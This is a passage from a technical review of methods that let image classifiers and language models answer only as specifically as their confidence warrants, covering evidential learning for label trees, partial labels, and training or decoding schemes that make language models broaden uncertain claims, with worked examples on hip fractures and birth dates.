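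Within a category, however, the formula multiplies every subtype by the same number. It can't change which subtype ranks first there, so the whole gain in accuracy comes from moving answers to a different category. It can't change the conditional subtype confidence either. For the first X-ray, suppose the second network gives 0.95 to intertrochanteric, 0.02 to subtrochanteric and 0.03 to intracapsular. The combined probabilities are:

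| | First network | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| A2 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Intertrochanteric (sum) | 0.88 | 0.996 |
| A1, given intertrochanteric | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Jain and colleagues prove that when the second network ranks the right category first, the true subtype's probability never falls, but neither does the probability of any wrong subtype in that category. If this fracture is an A2, the combination has made the classifier more confident in the wrong grade.

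They measured accuracy and the severity of mistakes, not calibration, and calibration may not improve. The combined probability for the category, 0.996, is higher than the probability from either network. That would be justified if the networks used independent evidence, but both use the same image and probably make many of the same mistakes, so multiplying their probabilities partly counts the same evidence twice. A more cautious method would keep the second network's 0.95 for the category and divide it among the grades in the first network's proportions, which gives A1 a probability of 0.49.

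The difference can change what a threshold rule returns. At a threshold of 0.50, the rule would return "intertrochanteric" from the first network's probabilities but "31-A1" from the combined ones, even though the second network never learned to tell the grades apart.

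## Can a classifier be trained to show where its evidence runs out?

Rules for backing off don't change a classifier's probabilities, but training can. Liu and Zhuang designed their method, H²EDL, to show whether a probability of 0.4 for the Boeing 737-800 reflects doubt about the variant or about the manufacturer. It puts a small classifier at each fork of the label tree. Each classifier gives a probability for every branch at its fork and estimates how much evidence supports those probabilities.

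### Counting evidence at each fork

The probabilities from a softmax don't show whether the model has learned much about the case. Evidential learning adds that information. At a fork with $K$ branches, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, zero or more, for each branch. The basic version of H²EDL adds 1 to each amount and divides by the total:

$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=K+\sum_j e_j$$

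The quantity $u$ is the vacuity, the share of belief that the evidence does not assign to any branch. With no evidence, the vacuity is 1 and every branch gets the same probability. As the evidence increases, the vacuity falls towards 0. The evidence is a number that the network learns to output, not a count of similar training images.

In Liu and Zhuang's illustration, the vacuity is 0.2 for the manufacturer, 0.5 for the family and 0.7 for the variant. A made-up tree with two manufacturers, five Boeing families and seven 737 variants gives the same values:

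| Fork | Branches | Evidence for the path | Evidence for other branches | Vacuity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer: Boeing | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Family: 737 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Variant: 737-800 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Multiplying down the path gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the 737 family and 0.54 × 0.3 = 0.16 for the 737-800. The last factor, 0.3, is the conditional subtype confidence.

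The same numbers give the share of belief that stops at each level. At the first fork, 0.2 of the belief stays uncommitted and 0.8 goes to Boeing. Half of that 0.8, or 0.4, stops at "Boeing", and the other half continues to "737", where 70% of it, or 0.28, stops. The remaining 0.12 goes to specific variants.

Vacuity can also separate cases that have the same probabilities. At a fork with two branches, evidence of 5 and 3 gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and so does evidence of 59 and 39. But the vacuity is 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Ideally, the first case would mean that the model has learned little about fractures like this one, and the second that it has learned a lot about them and surgeons split 60–40 over them.

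Vacuity is harder to compare across forks because it depends on the number of branches. With five units of evidence, vacuity is 0.29 at a fork with two branches and 0.5 at a fork with five.

For each training image, Liu and Zhuang train only the forks on the path to the true label. An image of a 737-800 trains the manufacturer fork, the Boeing fork and the 737 fork, but not the Airbus one. The main part of the loss at each fork is

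$$\sum_k (y_k-p_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true branch and 0 for the others. A second term penalises evidence for wrong branches, and a third adds a small amount of ordinary log loss on the subtype.

### Better calibration, similar accuracy

Liu and Zhuang tested H²EDL on 100 aircraft variants and on 40 kinds of skin lesion in a four-level tree. All the classifiers started from the same pretrained network and had the same amount of training. The accuracies below are balanced, so each subtype counts equally however many images it has. ECE is for the finest label and is given in percentage points.

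| | Aircraft accuracy | Aircraft ECE | Skin accuracy | Skin ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 53.6% | 19.5 | 32.9% | 31.4 |
| A softmax at each fork | 54.2% | 21.0 | 32.0% | 31.7 |
| Evidential, no tree | 50.1% | 10.1 | 29.3% | 14.9 |
| Evidential, preset groups of labels | 54.2% | 8.6 | 35.8% | 18.1 |
| H²EDL | 54.9% | 8.8 | 32.1% | 16.4 |

H²EDL roughly halved the ordinary classifier's ECE on both datasets, but its subtype accuracy was not clearly better on either. Most of the improvement in ECE seems to come from evidential learning rather than the tree. Adding a tree of ordinary softmaxes didn't help, and the two evidential classifiers without H²EDL's tree did about as well as H²EDL.

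The tree's benefit is clearer on other measures. H²EDL had the lowest log loss on skin lesions, at 1.80 against 1.99 for the next best classifier. Its mistakes on aircraft were also less serious, because when it named the wrong variant, it still got the manufacturer right 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary classifier.

Longer training made the ordinary classifier more overconfident. Doubling the length of training on aircraft raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 19.5 to 24.1 points without improving its accuracy, while H²EDL's ECE barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

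The two classifiers' ECEs did not differ clearly at the manufacturer level, but a gap appeared further down the tree. Temperature scaling could produce a similar pattern, although Liu and Zhuang argue that a constant temperature would have changed all levels alike. Suppose a classifier gives 0.90 and 0.09 to two subtypes of one category, and 0.01 to a subtype of another. A temperature of 2 lowers the first subtype's confidence by 20 points, to 0.70, but the category's by only 6, from 0.99 to 0.93. The comparison did not include an ordinary classifier with temperature scaling, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

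An ECE for the finest label also mixes doubt about the category with doubt about the subtype, so these results don't establish that H²EDL's conditional subtype confidence is calibrated. Liu and Zhuang also don't claim that H²EDL is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They expect evidential learning to pull probabilities towards their starting values without changing the order of the cases. The order could change in principle, because cases with little evidence get pulled further, but no results yet show that H²EDL helps users tell which predicted variants are wrong.

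Subtype accuracy may be a poor way to compare these methods on skin lesions. The classifiers got the subtype wrong for about 43% of the images, and Liu and Zhuang trace most of those errors to a single four-way choice. A method that separates subtypes better gains little if the classifier has already chosen the wrong branch. At any given depth, the methods' accuracies differed by at most 1.3 points.

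Other figures in the paper suggest that most errors may not begin at the top level. If 70–74% of them did, the broad class would be wrong for about 31% of the images, yet H²EDL's balanced accuracy at that level was 88%. Its errors also began an average of 1.28 forks below the top. With four levels, that average could be at most 0.9 if at least 70% of errors began at the top. Only 30% of H²EDL's errors kept the right label at the second level, so much of the difficulty probably lies there.

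### What vacuity leaves out

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) argues that evidential scores can be useful for comparisons, such as picking out the more unfamiliar of two inputs, but that their size has no reliable meaning. On this analysis, vacuity can't be read as the amount that a model doesn't know.

The vacuity H²EDL learns depends partly on how strongly its loss penalizes evidence for wrong branches and on when training stops, not only on what the data can support. If labels for a certain kind of image split 60–40, the best probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 however much evidence the network outputs. But the second part of the loss falls from 0.044 to 0.005 as $S$, which grows with the evidence, rises from 10 to 100. More evidence always lowers this part of the loss, while the penalty pushes the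 other way.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning to study clicks on search results. It cites a proof that some of these losses favour complete certainty about the probabilities, but still uses the method as a heuristic, relying on early stopping and an extra loss term to prevent that outcome.

Too strong a penalty causes the opposite problem. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that training can stall when the evidence for an image is near zero, because the loss then gives the network almost no signal to learn from. Liu and Zhuang saw a similar failure with another evidential method, I-EDL. At its published setting, its evidence fell to zero on the 100 aircraft variants and accuracy was 16.9%. After they changed the setting, accuracy rose to 54.9%, but the ECE was still 45.6 points. The retuned model was probably far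 too underconfident, because overconfidence alone could produce an ECE that large only if average confidence exceeded 100%.

Liu and Zhuang describe the shares of belief that stop at each level as a breakdown of the prediction, not a calibrated measure of ignorance. A vacuity of 0.7 at the variant fork therefore doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that the variant is wrong.

### Labels that stop at the category

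Many training images have no subtype label. A clinic may record that a lesion is melanocytic, for example, but not which kind. H²EDL can learn from such a label by training the forks down to "melanocytic" and skipping the ones below it.

To test this, Liu and Zhuang removed everything below the broad class from three quarters of the skin-lesion labels. They compared H²EDL with an ordinary classifier that either dropped those images or treated every subtype in the broad class as equally likely. The accuracies before and after were:

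| | Broad class (balanced) | Subtype |
|---|---|---|
| H²EDL | 87.4% → 87.0% | 56.2% → 51.2% |
| Ordinary, images dropped | 86.6% → 82.8% | 55.8% → 52.0% |
| Ordinary, subtypes equally likely | 86.6% → 82.9% | 55.8% → 37.6% |

H²EDL's performance on the broad class hardly fell. Dropping the images gave slightly higher subtype accuracy than H²EDL, but the expected calibration error (ECE) on subtypes was 28.5 points, compared with 7.2 for H²EDL.

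The test doesn't compare H²EDL with an ordinary classifier that also learns from broad labels. Such a classifier can be trained by adding up the probabilities of the subtypes under the broad label and taking the log loss of the sum. *Arbor* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) describes this as the standard method. It uses the image without assigning it a made-up subtype, so it might have matched H²EDL on the broad class.

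Liu and Zhuang also chose, effectively at random, which labels to shorten. In real collections, some subtypes may never get a label of their own. Mohammad and Younis give the example of merging two sets of ship photographs. In one set, container ships are labelled "container ship". The other set contains all the bulk carriers, and every ship in it is labelled "cargo ship". The merged set therefore has photographs labelled "container ship" but none labelled "bulk carrier".

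Standard training then doesn't reward the classifier for leaving the type open. The loss on a photograph of a bulk carrier is the same whether the classifier gives "container ship" a probability of 0.95 or divides that 0.95 among all the cargo types. Only the named types receive their own labels, so the classifier learns to give them the probability and calls the bulk carrier a container ship.

Arbor adds an "unknown type" option to every category that has a subtype without labels. For an image labelled only with the category, its loss is

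$$-\ln\Bigl(p_{\text{unknown}}+\hat q\sum_\ell p_\ell\Bigr)$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the probability of each subtype $\ell$ in the category, and $\hat q$ is the estimated chance that an image of a named subtype carries only the category label. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.9, and 95% of the photographs with a certain appearance say only "cargo ship". That is slightly more than named types alone would produce. If half of these ships were bulk carriers, all of those would say "cargo ship", as would 90% of the others, which makes 95% in total. The lowest average loss therefore gives "unknown type" a probability of 0.5:

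$$p_{\text{unknown}}=\frac{0.95-0.90}{1-0.90}=0.5$$

To test Arbor, Mohammad and Younis reduced 90% of the labels for named subtypes to the category and left one subtype in each category unnamed. Arbor correctly answered with the category for 85% of images of unnamed subtypes on cars, 76% on birds and 83% on aircraft, compared with 6%, 14% and 8% for a classifier with a softmax at each fork. When Arbor and the best method both had to name a subtype, Arbor was within 1.6 points of the best method on the named subtypes. In normal use, though, Arbor more often stopped at the category for subtypes it could have named.

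The softmax result suggests that H²EDL could have the same problem, because it learns from category labels in much the same way. Skipping the lower forks allows the network to have a high vacuity for a bulk carrier, but the loss doesn't reward this. Nobody has reported how H²EDL handles an unnamed subtype.

Arbor can't estimate $\hat q$ from the labels alone, so it assumes that the subtypes in a category are equally common. If a named subtype is labelled unusually rarely, Arbor may mistake some images of that subtype for an unknown one. Arbor also assumes that, within a subtype, clear and unclear images are equally likely to lose their specific label.

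Park, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, study image collections where that assumption fails. A distant bird may be labeled only "bird", while a close-up is labeled "bald eagle". To imitate this, they kept each image's specific labels only as far down the tree as an existing vision-language model could predict them correctly. In their version of ImageNet, 39% of the images kept only the broadest of three labels. With labels missing in this way, the share of images that existing methods classified correctly at every level fell by up to 40% on a large set of species photographs.

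Such labels are a problem for confidence as well as accuracy. If only clear images have subtype labels, the lower forks are trained only on clear images, so training gives no measure of how often they would be wrong on a distant bird. H²EDL's low ECE after random shortening doesn't show how well calibrated it would be with labels like these.

Park and colleagues also compared two ways to choose how specific an answer should be. One returned the narrowest label with enough confidence. The other made a separate prediction at each level and returned the narrowest one that was consistent with the predictions at broader levels. The second method was more reliable, and its correct answers were more specific. Disagreement between levels may therefore reveal uncertainty about the subtype that doesn't show up in the confidence at each level.

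### Rewarding agreement between levels

Two other methods from 2026 add loss terms to make predictions more consistent across levels of the tree. *HierUQ*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, is for blurred, noisy, low-resolution or partly hidden images. It predicts probabilities separately at each level and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a category's predicted probability and the sum of its subtypes' probabilities. It also applies the Brier score and log loss at every level and learns when to move up to a broader label.

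A classifier can be overconfident about subtypes even when its category and subtype probabilities agree. If a category and one of its subtypes both have a probability of 0.95, the subtype probabilities add up to the category's and the penalty is zero, even though the subtype's probability given the category is 1. The other scores can penalise that mistake, but only as far as it can be detected from the training labels.

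*HierUQ* also trains a separate confidence estimate for each level, and one term in its loss pulls that estimate towards the highest class probability. If that probability is too high, the term will pull the estimate up too. Temperature scaling can correct some of the excess afterwards, but HierUQ fits a different temperature at each level, so the category's probability may no longer equal the sum of its subtypes' probabilities.

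The reported gains are in accuracy. Papernotes' online summary, *HierUQ*, reports 92.2% for types of ship, against 88.9% for the best earlier method, and 85.7% for bird species, against 83.0%. It lists no expected calibration error (ECE), so the accuracy gains are weak evidence that HierUQ's confidence falls by the right amount when an image is too blurred to show the species.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes a model that can assign belief to groups of easily confused subtypes as well as to single ones. If the model assigns 0.5 to "rose or tulip", 0.4 to "rose" and 0.1 to "tulip", splitting the shared 0.5 equally gives rose a probability of 0.65 and tulip 0.35. Separate terms in the loss train the model to assign belief to groups that contain the true label, keep the amounts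 of belief valid, and make its subtype and category predictions agree.

They tested it on the CIFAR-100 images and on a set of iNaturalist photographs, where the fine labels were 50 families rather than species. The ranges below cover the main settings they report:

| | Ordinary classifier | With belief in groups |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: fine accuracy | 85.7% | 85.8–86.0% |
| CIFAR-100: fine ECE | 1.1 points | 4.4–4.8 points |
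| CIFAR-100: broad ECE | 0.5 points | 1.3–1.6 points |
| iNaturalist: fine accuracy | 79.0% | 82.0–85.1% |
| iNaturalist: fine ECE | 3.4 points | 6.7–9.2 points |
| iNaturalist: broad ECE | 1.4 points | 0.9–1.1 points |

Accuracy on families improved, and the two levels agreed more often on both datasets. The paper also describes a dramatic improvement in calibration for families, but its figures show that the expected calibration error (ECE) nearly doubled or rose even more. Only the broad iNaturalist labels became better calibrated.

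The probabilities also became much more concentrated on single labels, which is consistent with overconfidence. The agreement term may be part of the cause because it gives a single label more weight than a group. Moving belief from "rose or tulip" to "rose" can therefore lower the loss even when the picture doesn't show which flower it is.

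## Can language models learn to answer only as specifically as they know?

Because a language model can answer in any words, it can give a broader answer, such as "an intertrochanteric fracture" or "born in 1879", without the tree of labels a classifier needs to do so. But language models tend to give the narrow answer even when it is a guess, probably in part because of how developers score them.

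### Why tests reward a specific guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no points for a blank answer. Such an exam rewards precise guesses over vague ones, since "September 30" can earn a point and "Sometime in autumn" can't. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know".

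Suppose a model is 95% sure that someone was born in 1879, but its best guess at the exact date has a 20% chance of being right. If the answer key accepts only the full date, guessing it earns 0.20 points on average, while answering "1879" or "I don't know" earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. At a target of 75%, this formula gives a deduction of 3 points, though the paper prints 2. The exact date then earns 0.20 − 0.80 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so "I don't know" is better.

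But "1879" still gets no credit, so the penalty alone teaches a model to abstain rather than give a less specific answer. The answer key also has to give the year some credit, but less than the full date, or a model could score best by always answering with the century.

### Returning what several answers share

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions, each with correct answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, it accepts Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches at any level, and a separate score gives more credit to more specific matches.

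DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation) is a proposed method for producing such answers. It samples several answers to the same question, then has a language model write the most specific answer consistent with all of them. Asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. Each date was wrong, but the year was right, and DRAG would answer "1958".

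The tests used PaLM 2, an old Google model. With ordinary decoding, accepting broader answers raised its accuracy by only about 5 points, because it seldom gave any. With DRAG, the gain was nearly 20 points. On the medium-sized PaLM 2, DRAG and a prompt that allowed "I don't know" each cut errors from 50% to around 36%. With the prompt, errors fell because the model declined about 20% of the questions, while with DRAG it declined 7% and gave a correct broad answer to 20%.

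Accuracy on the narrowest answers fell steeply for obscure subjects, but accuracy held up when a correct answer at any level of specificity counted. The models may have known the category but not the subtype, though Yona and colleagues point out that broad answers are also easier to guess. For example, a model can answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person.

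### Training a model on its own agreement

DRAG needs many samples for every question. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, tried to train models to give the right level of detail in a single answer. They used four open models: LFM2.5-1.2B, Ministral 3 3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

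Most of the training questions were about when and where well-known people were born and died. For each question, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers from the model and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported. Suppose that for Einstein's birth, 9 answers give 14 March 1879, 4 give other days that month, 5 give other months of 1879, and 2 give 1880. Only 9 support the day and 13 the month, but 18 support the year, so the model trains on "Einstein was born in 1879". If no value has at least 16 supporting answers, it trains on "I don't know".

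Requiring 16 of 20 samples to agree is less strict than requiring all 20. If each sample has a 95% chance of naming the same year, all 20 will agree only 36% of the time, but at least 16 will agree more than 99% of the time.

The targets depend on the model. Gemma's samples agreed on an exact day for 1,318 questions, while LFM's agreed for only 89. Gemma had 105 "I don't know" targets and LFM had 748. Nobody checked the targets against the correct answers. The aim was to get each model to express what it already produced consistently, not to teach it new facts.

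Ellinger and Groh used a recognition test to choose a smaller set of training targets. GRANOLA-EQ accepts "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist" as the author of *The Golden Gate*. They compared each right answer with 20 wrong ones of the same kind and level. The model passed a level if it gave the right answer a higher average token probability than all 20 wrong ones, under three wordings of the question. They started at the broadest level, moved to more specific ones until the model failed, and trained it on the last answer that passed.

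This is closer to the problem of subtypes, because a model may be able to tell a novelist from a painter but not one Scottish novelist from another. However, the test supplied only 69 to 85 targets per model, compared with more than 3,000 from the first method. For LFM, adding these targets raised accuracy by 5 points on dates and 11 on places, but the overall score described below barely changed.

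### Scoring a right year and a wrong day

To reward detail and penalise errors together, Ellinger and Groh define a utility. A right answer earns

$$G=\frac{\log(W/w)}{\log(W/w_{\min})}$$

where $w$ is the span of time that the answer leaves open, $w_{\min}$ is one day, and $W$ is 1,000 years, the span assumed before any answer. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0.

A correct year narrows 365,000 possible days to 365, so it scores log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.54. A correct decade scores 0.36, a correct month 0.73 and a correct day 1. A wrong day scores −1 even if its year is correct.

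For the earlier model, the expected utility of giving the exact date is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. For the year, it is 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.46, so the model should give the year. If it were certain of the year, it should give the exact date only when more than 77% confident of it, which is close to the 80% agreement the training required.

For places, the same formula counts how many of the 1,092 cities in the data are consistent with an answer. The climbing rule for classifiers used the same measure of how specific a label is, and here it is combined with a penalty for errors.

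### Fewer wrong dates, except from Gemma

Ellinger and Groh report scores both with and without the penalty for errors, and the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers. On dates for people left out of training, the four models changed as follows:

| | Right at some level | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 13.8% → 56.0% | 85.5% → 14.5% | 0.6% → 29.6% |
| Ministral | 38.4% → 69.5% | 61.3% → 10.4% | 0.3% → 20.1% |
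| Qwen | 61.0% → 70.1% | 39.0% → 19.5% | 0% → 10.4% |
| Gemma | 50.0% → 62.6% | 48.4% → 35.8% | 1.6% → 1.6% |

Qwen's errors halved. Ministral's fell by five sixths, partly because it declined to answer a fifth of the questions. Errors fell least for Gemma, the largest model, which still gave a wrong date more than a third of the time.

The next table gives average utility, multiplied by 100. The last column shows a simple baseline that cuts every answer from the untrained model to the same level of detail, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh picked the level that scored best on the test itself, which gives this baseline an advantage.

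| | Before training | After training | DRAG | Best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −73.5 | 3.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 |
| Ministral, dates | −23.8 | 29.6 | −32.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen, dates | 20.0 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 29.3 |
| Gemma, dates | −2.6 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 29.9 |
| LFM, places | −34.1 | 9.5 | −34.7 | −7.8 |
| Ministral, places | −12.0 | 4.8 | 16.6 | −4.0 |
| Qwen, places | −19.3 | 12.5 | 18.0 | −7.8 |
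| Gemma, places | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 19.2 |

For the three smaller models, training beat always answering at a fixed level of specificity on both dates and places, though LFM's lead on dates was negligible. This comparison matters because a model could raise its score just by always being vague, as the fixed level does. Qwen's lead on dates is less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 16.4. Its lead over DRAG on dates could easily be due to chance, but the trained model needs only one answer, while DRAG needs 20.

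For Gemma, always giving the year would have worked much better than training. One likely reason is that its samples agreed too easily. Requiring all 20 samples to agree would have raised the average utility of Gemma's date targets from 26 to 36 while losing few questions. Ellinger and Groh used the same rule for every model and did not retrain Gemma with a stricter one.

These scores also depend on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Qwen's score on dates falls from 59.0 to 57.0 after training because its correct answers become less detailed. After training, Ministral declined to answer about 62% of the questions about places, which helps only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

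### Other kinds of question

Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on four kinds of fact left out of training, such as who wrote a book or who is married to whom. Qwen's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 52.8%, but 19% of its answers were correct and contained only a stock phrase such as "was written by an author". The share of answers that were correct and more informative than that rose from 20.3% to 32.8%, which is a better measure of the gain.

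Gemma's accuracy rose as well, from 25.4% to 36.2%, but its errors rose from 24% to 61%. It declined about half of these questions before training and 3% afterwards. Under a rule that ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, the untrained Gemma did better in 1,103 of the comparisons. In 916 of those, training had replaced an abstention with an error. Only about 2% of Gemma's training targets were "I don't know", so training probably taught it to answer regardless of the question.

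The most direct evidence that the models respond to their own doubt comes from comparing their answers before and after training. Ellinger and Groh compared the quarter of questions on which the untrained model had the lowest average token probability with the quarter on which it had the highest. Another language model judged which answers had become broader after training. For every model on all three question sets, the odds that an answer had become broader were higher in the low-confidence quarter, by a factor of 1.31 to 11.26.

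If training broadened 20% of the high-confidence answers, the largest factor, 11.26 (Qwen on GRANOLA-EQ), would mean it broadened 74% of the low-confidence ones. The smallest, 1.31 (LFM on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions), would mean only 25%. The pattern mostly held after accounting for the length and detail of the original answers. It was weakest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where several results could be due to chance.

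So the training does more than make every answer vaguer. But a low-confidence answer can still be correct, so these odds don't show whether the models broadened the answers that needed it.

### Training for more detail

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which a model answers less specifically than it could. For example, a model may answer that Barack Obama was born in the United States even though it could have named Honolulu. The method therefore pushes models towards narrower answers.

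In the first stage, the model answers a question. If the answer is right but broad, the model trains on a right answer one level narrower. If the answer is wrong, the model trains on "I don't know". The second stage rewards a right answer with $1/\sqrt{j}$, where $j$ is 1 for the narrowest level, 2 for the next and so on. Abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1.

The second stage can favour a broader answer. A correct answer at the third level scores 0.58, so a model that is certain of that level should answer at the narrowest level only if it is more than 79% sure. The first stage can't do this because its target is never a broader answer. A model that called an A1 fracture "31-A2" would learn to say "I don't know", losing the correct "intertrochanteric" along with the wrong grade.

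On GRANOLA-EQ, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8% and its score for detail from 53.4 to 64.2. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, the model got 70.1% of the questions it attempted right, up from 53.5%, but its correct answers fell from 53.5% to 47.2% of all questions. Cohen and colleagues also found signs that the model had learned to treat longer answers as more informative.

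Cohen and colleagues take the narrower answer from a dataset, so a model may learn to state details it didn't have before, whereas Ellinger and Groh mostly use details that the model already repeats. If the model can't recognise a subtype, the first method risks training it to make more specific guesses.

### Backing off one claim at a time

A biography or a radiology report makes many claims, and a model may have high confidence in only some of them. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, extend their earlier work on classifiers to such text using selective abstraction, a method that needs no training. The model writes an answer, splits it into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, it writes several broader versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim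 if none qualifies, and then rewrites the text.

For example, a model that is unsure of the day in "Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897" could give only the month and year, or only the year. Goren and colleagues measure how much detail a claim keeps by reusing their coverage formula for label trees, but they count the people in the Wikidata database who fit the claim instead of the leaves under a label. "Born in London" fits 20,313 of about 12.4 million people and scores 0.39, while "born in England" scores 0.28.

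They tested five models on requests for biographies and compared their method with deleting doubtful claims. Averaged over levels of retained detail, broadening the claims cut the error rate by 20.7%, and by 35.6% for GPT-5.2. On LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects, the average reduction was 13.2%. At equal levels of detail, a version of DRAG adapted to long answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on LongFact.

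The method relies on the model's stated confidence, which worked better here than the token-based scores that Goren and colleagues tried. It would help little with the hip fractures in *Between Accessibility and Reliability*, because GPT-5.4 was almost as confident when it named the wrong broad fracture pattern as when it named the right one.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid that weakness in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* by checking claims against evidence. They list an unsupported subtype as one way an answer can be too precise. Their system scores how well the evidence supports each claim and a broader version of it, then keeps the claim, replaces it with the broader version or leaves it out. It sets the thresholds for these choices on separate examples.

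They ran it on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 made in response to 2,280 LongFact prompts. A supported claim scored 1, a supported broader version 0.6, an omission 0 and an unsupported claim −1:

| | Claims supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or discard each whole answer | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Broaden or delete doubtful claims | 98.7% | 0.913 |

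Most of the gain comes from deletion. The published totals imply that the full system broadened only about 260 claims and deleted 620. With thresholds fixed in advance, the system broadened about 2,100 claims and scored just 0.852, because many of them didn't need broadening. Broadening helped little here because most of GPT-5.4's claims were already supported. It would help more with a model that gets most fracture grades wrong.

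Huang and colleagues warn that vague answers can make a weak system look trustworthy. They recommend reporting both how much detail a system keeps in its answers and how often it is right.

### When all the samples are wrong

Both DRAG and Ellinger and Groh's training treat agreement between samples as a sign of knowledge. But a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. All 20 of Gemma's answers gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. Before training, Gemma gave an exact day in 1898. Afterwards it left out the doubtful day but still gave the wrong year.

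*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake of this kind a self-consistent error, meaning that the model's usual answer is wrong and 15 further samples all agree with it. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a measure of how much samples differ in meaning detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.88 for other errors. A low figure is almost inevitable, because samples of a right answer can't agree more than samples of a self-consistent error do.

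How common such errors are matters more. The same paper cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Ellinger and Groh required about the same level of agreement, so on questions like these, nearly half of the training targets would be false.

Some agreement on wrong answers comes from chance rather than a false belief. Even among random guesses, one answer will be the most common, and *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that this effect explained essentially all of the wrong agreement in the open models it tested. But chance can't explain agreement as strong as 16 out of 20. If a model guessed at random among three fracture grades, any one grade would reach 16 in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sets of 20 answers. A model that gives the same wrong grade that often is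 favoring it consistently, such as by calling every unclear fracture A2.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such habits. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, and a model may draw on that association both when it correctly says that he worked there and when it wrongly says that he was born there. To separate errors of this kind from errors that had little to do with the person named, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's output changed.

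In Llama-3-8B, errors based on an association looked much like correct recall inside the model. Standard detection methods had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. Training the model to refuse worked on only 33% of the association-based errors, compared with 82% of the others. Association-based errors made up 14% of answers about the best-known group of subjects and 1% of answers about the least known. Most of Ellinger and Groh's training questions were about famous people, so their training targets may contain more of these errors than targets about obscure people would.

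### From dates to subtypes

Dates and places are only an analogy for close subtypes. A full date includes the year, so a model that gives the right date also gives the right year. But a model can name the right subtype and still get the category wrong if it doesn't know the taxonomy. GPT-4o, for example, often named a plant species correctly but put it in the wrong family. Even for places, Ellinger and Groh looked up each city's country in Wikidata, so their training may have taught the model some broader answers it didn't already know.

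The uncertainty also has a different source. A model that can't give someone's birthday is missing a fact, and the question contains no further clue. When a model can't grade a fracture, it may lack the skill, or the X-ray may not show the grade. Training on agreement among the model's sampled answers could teach it to say "intertrochanteric" in both cases, but not if it defaults to one grade, because then the samples won't disagree.

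The utility does carry over to the hip tree, which has six leaves. A correct grade scores 1, a correct "intertrochanteric" scores 0.39, and a wrong answer loses 1. For the first X-ray in this report, the model gives A2 a probability of 0.34 and intertrochanteric 0.92. Naming the grade therefore has an expected utility of 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32, while naming the category has 0.92 × 0.39 − 0.08 = 0.28, so the model should name only the category. A surgeon might set the penalty for a wrong grade higher or lower than 1, which would change how confident the model must be for a guess to be worthwhile.

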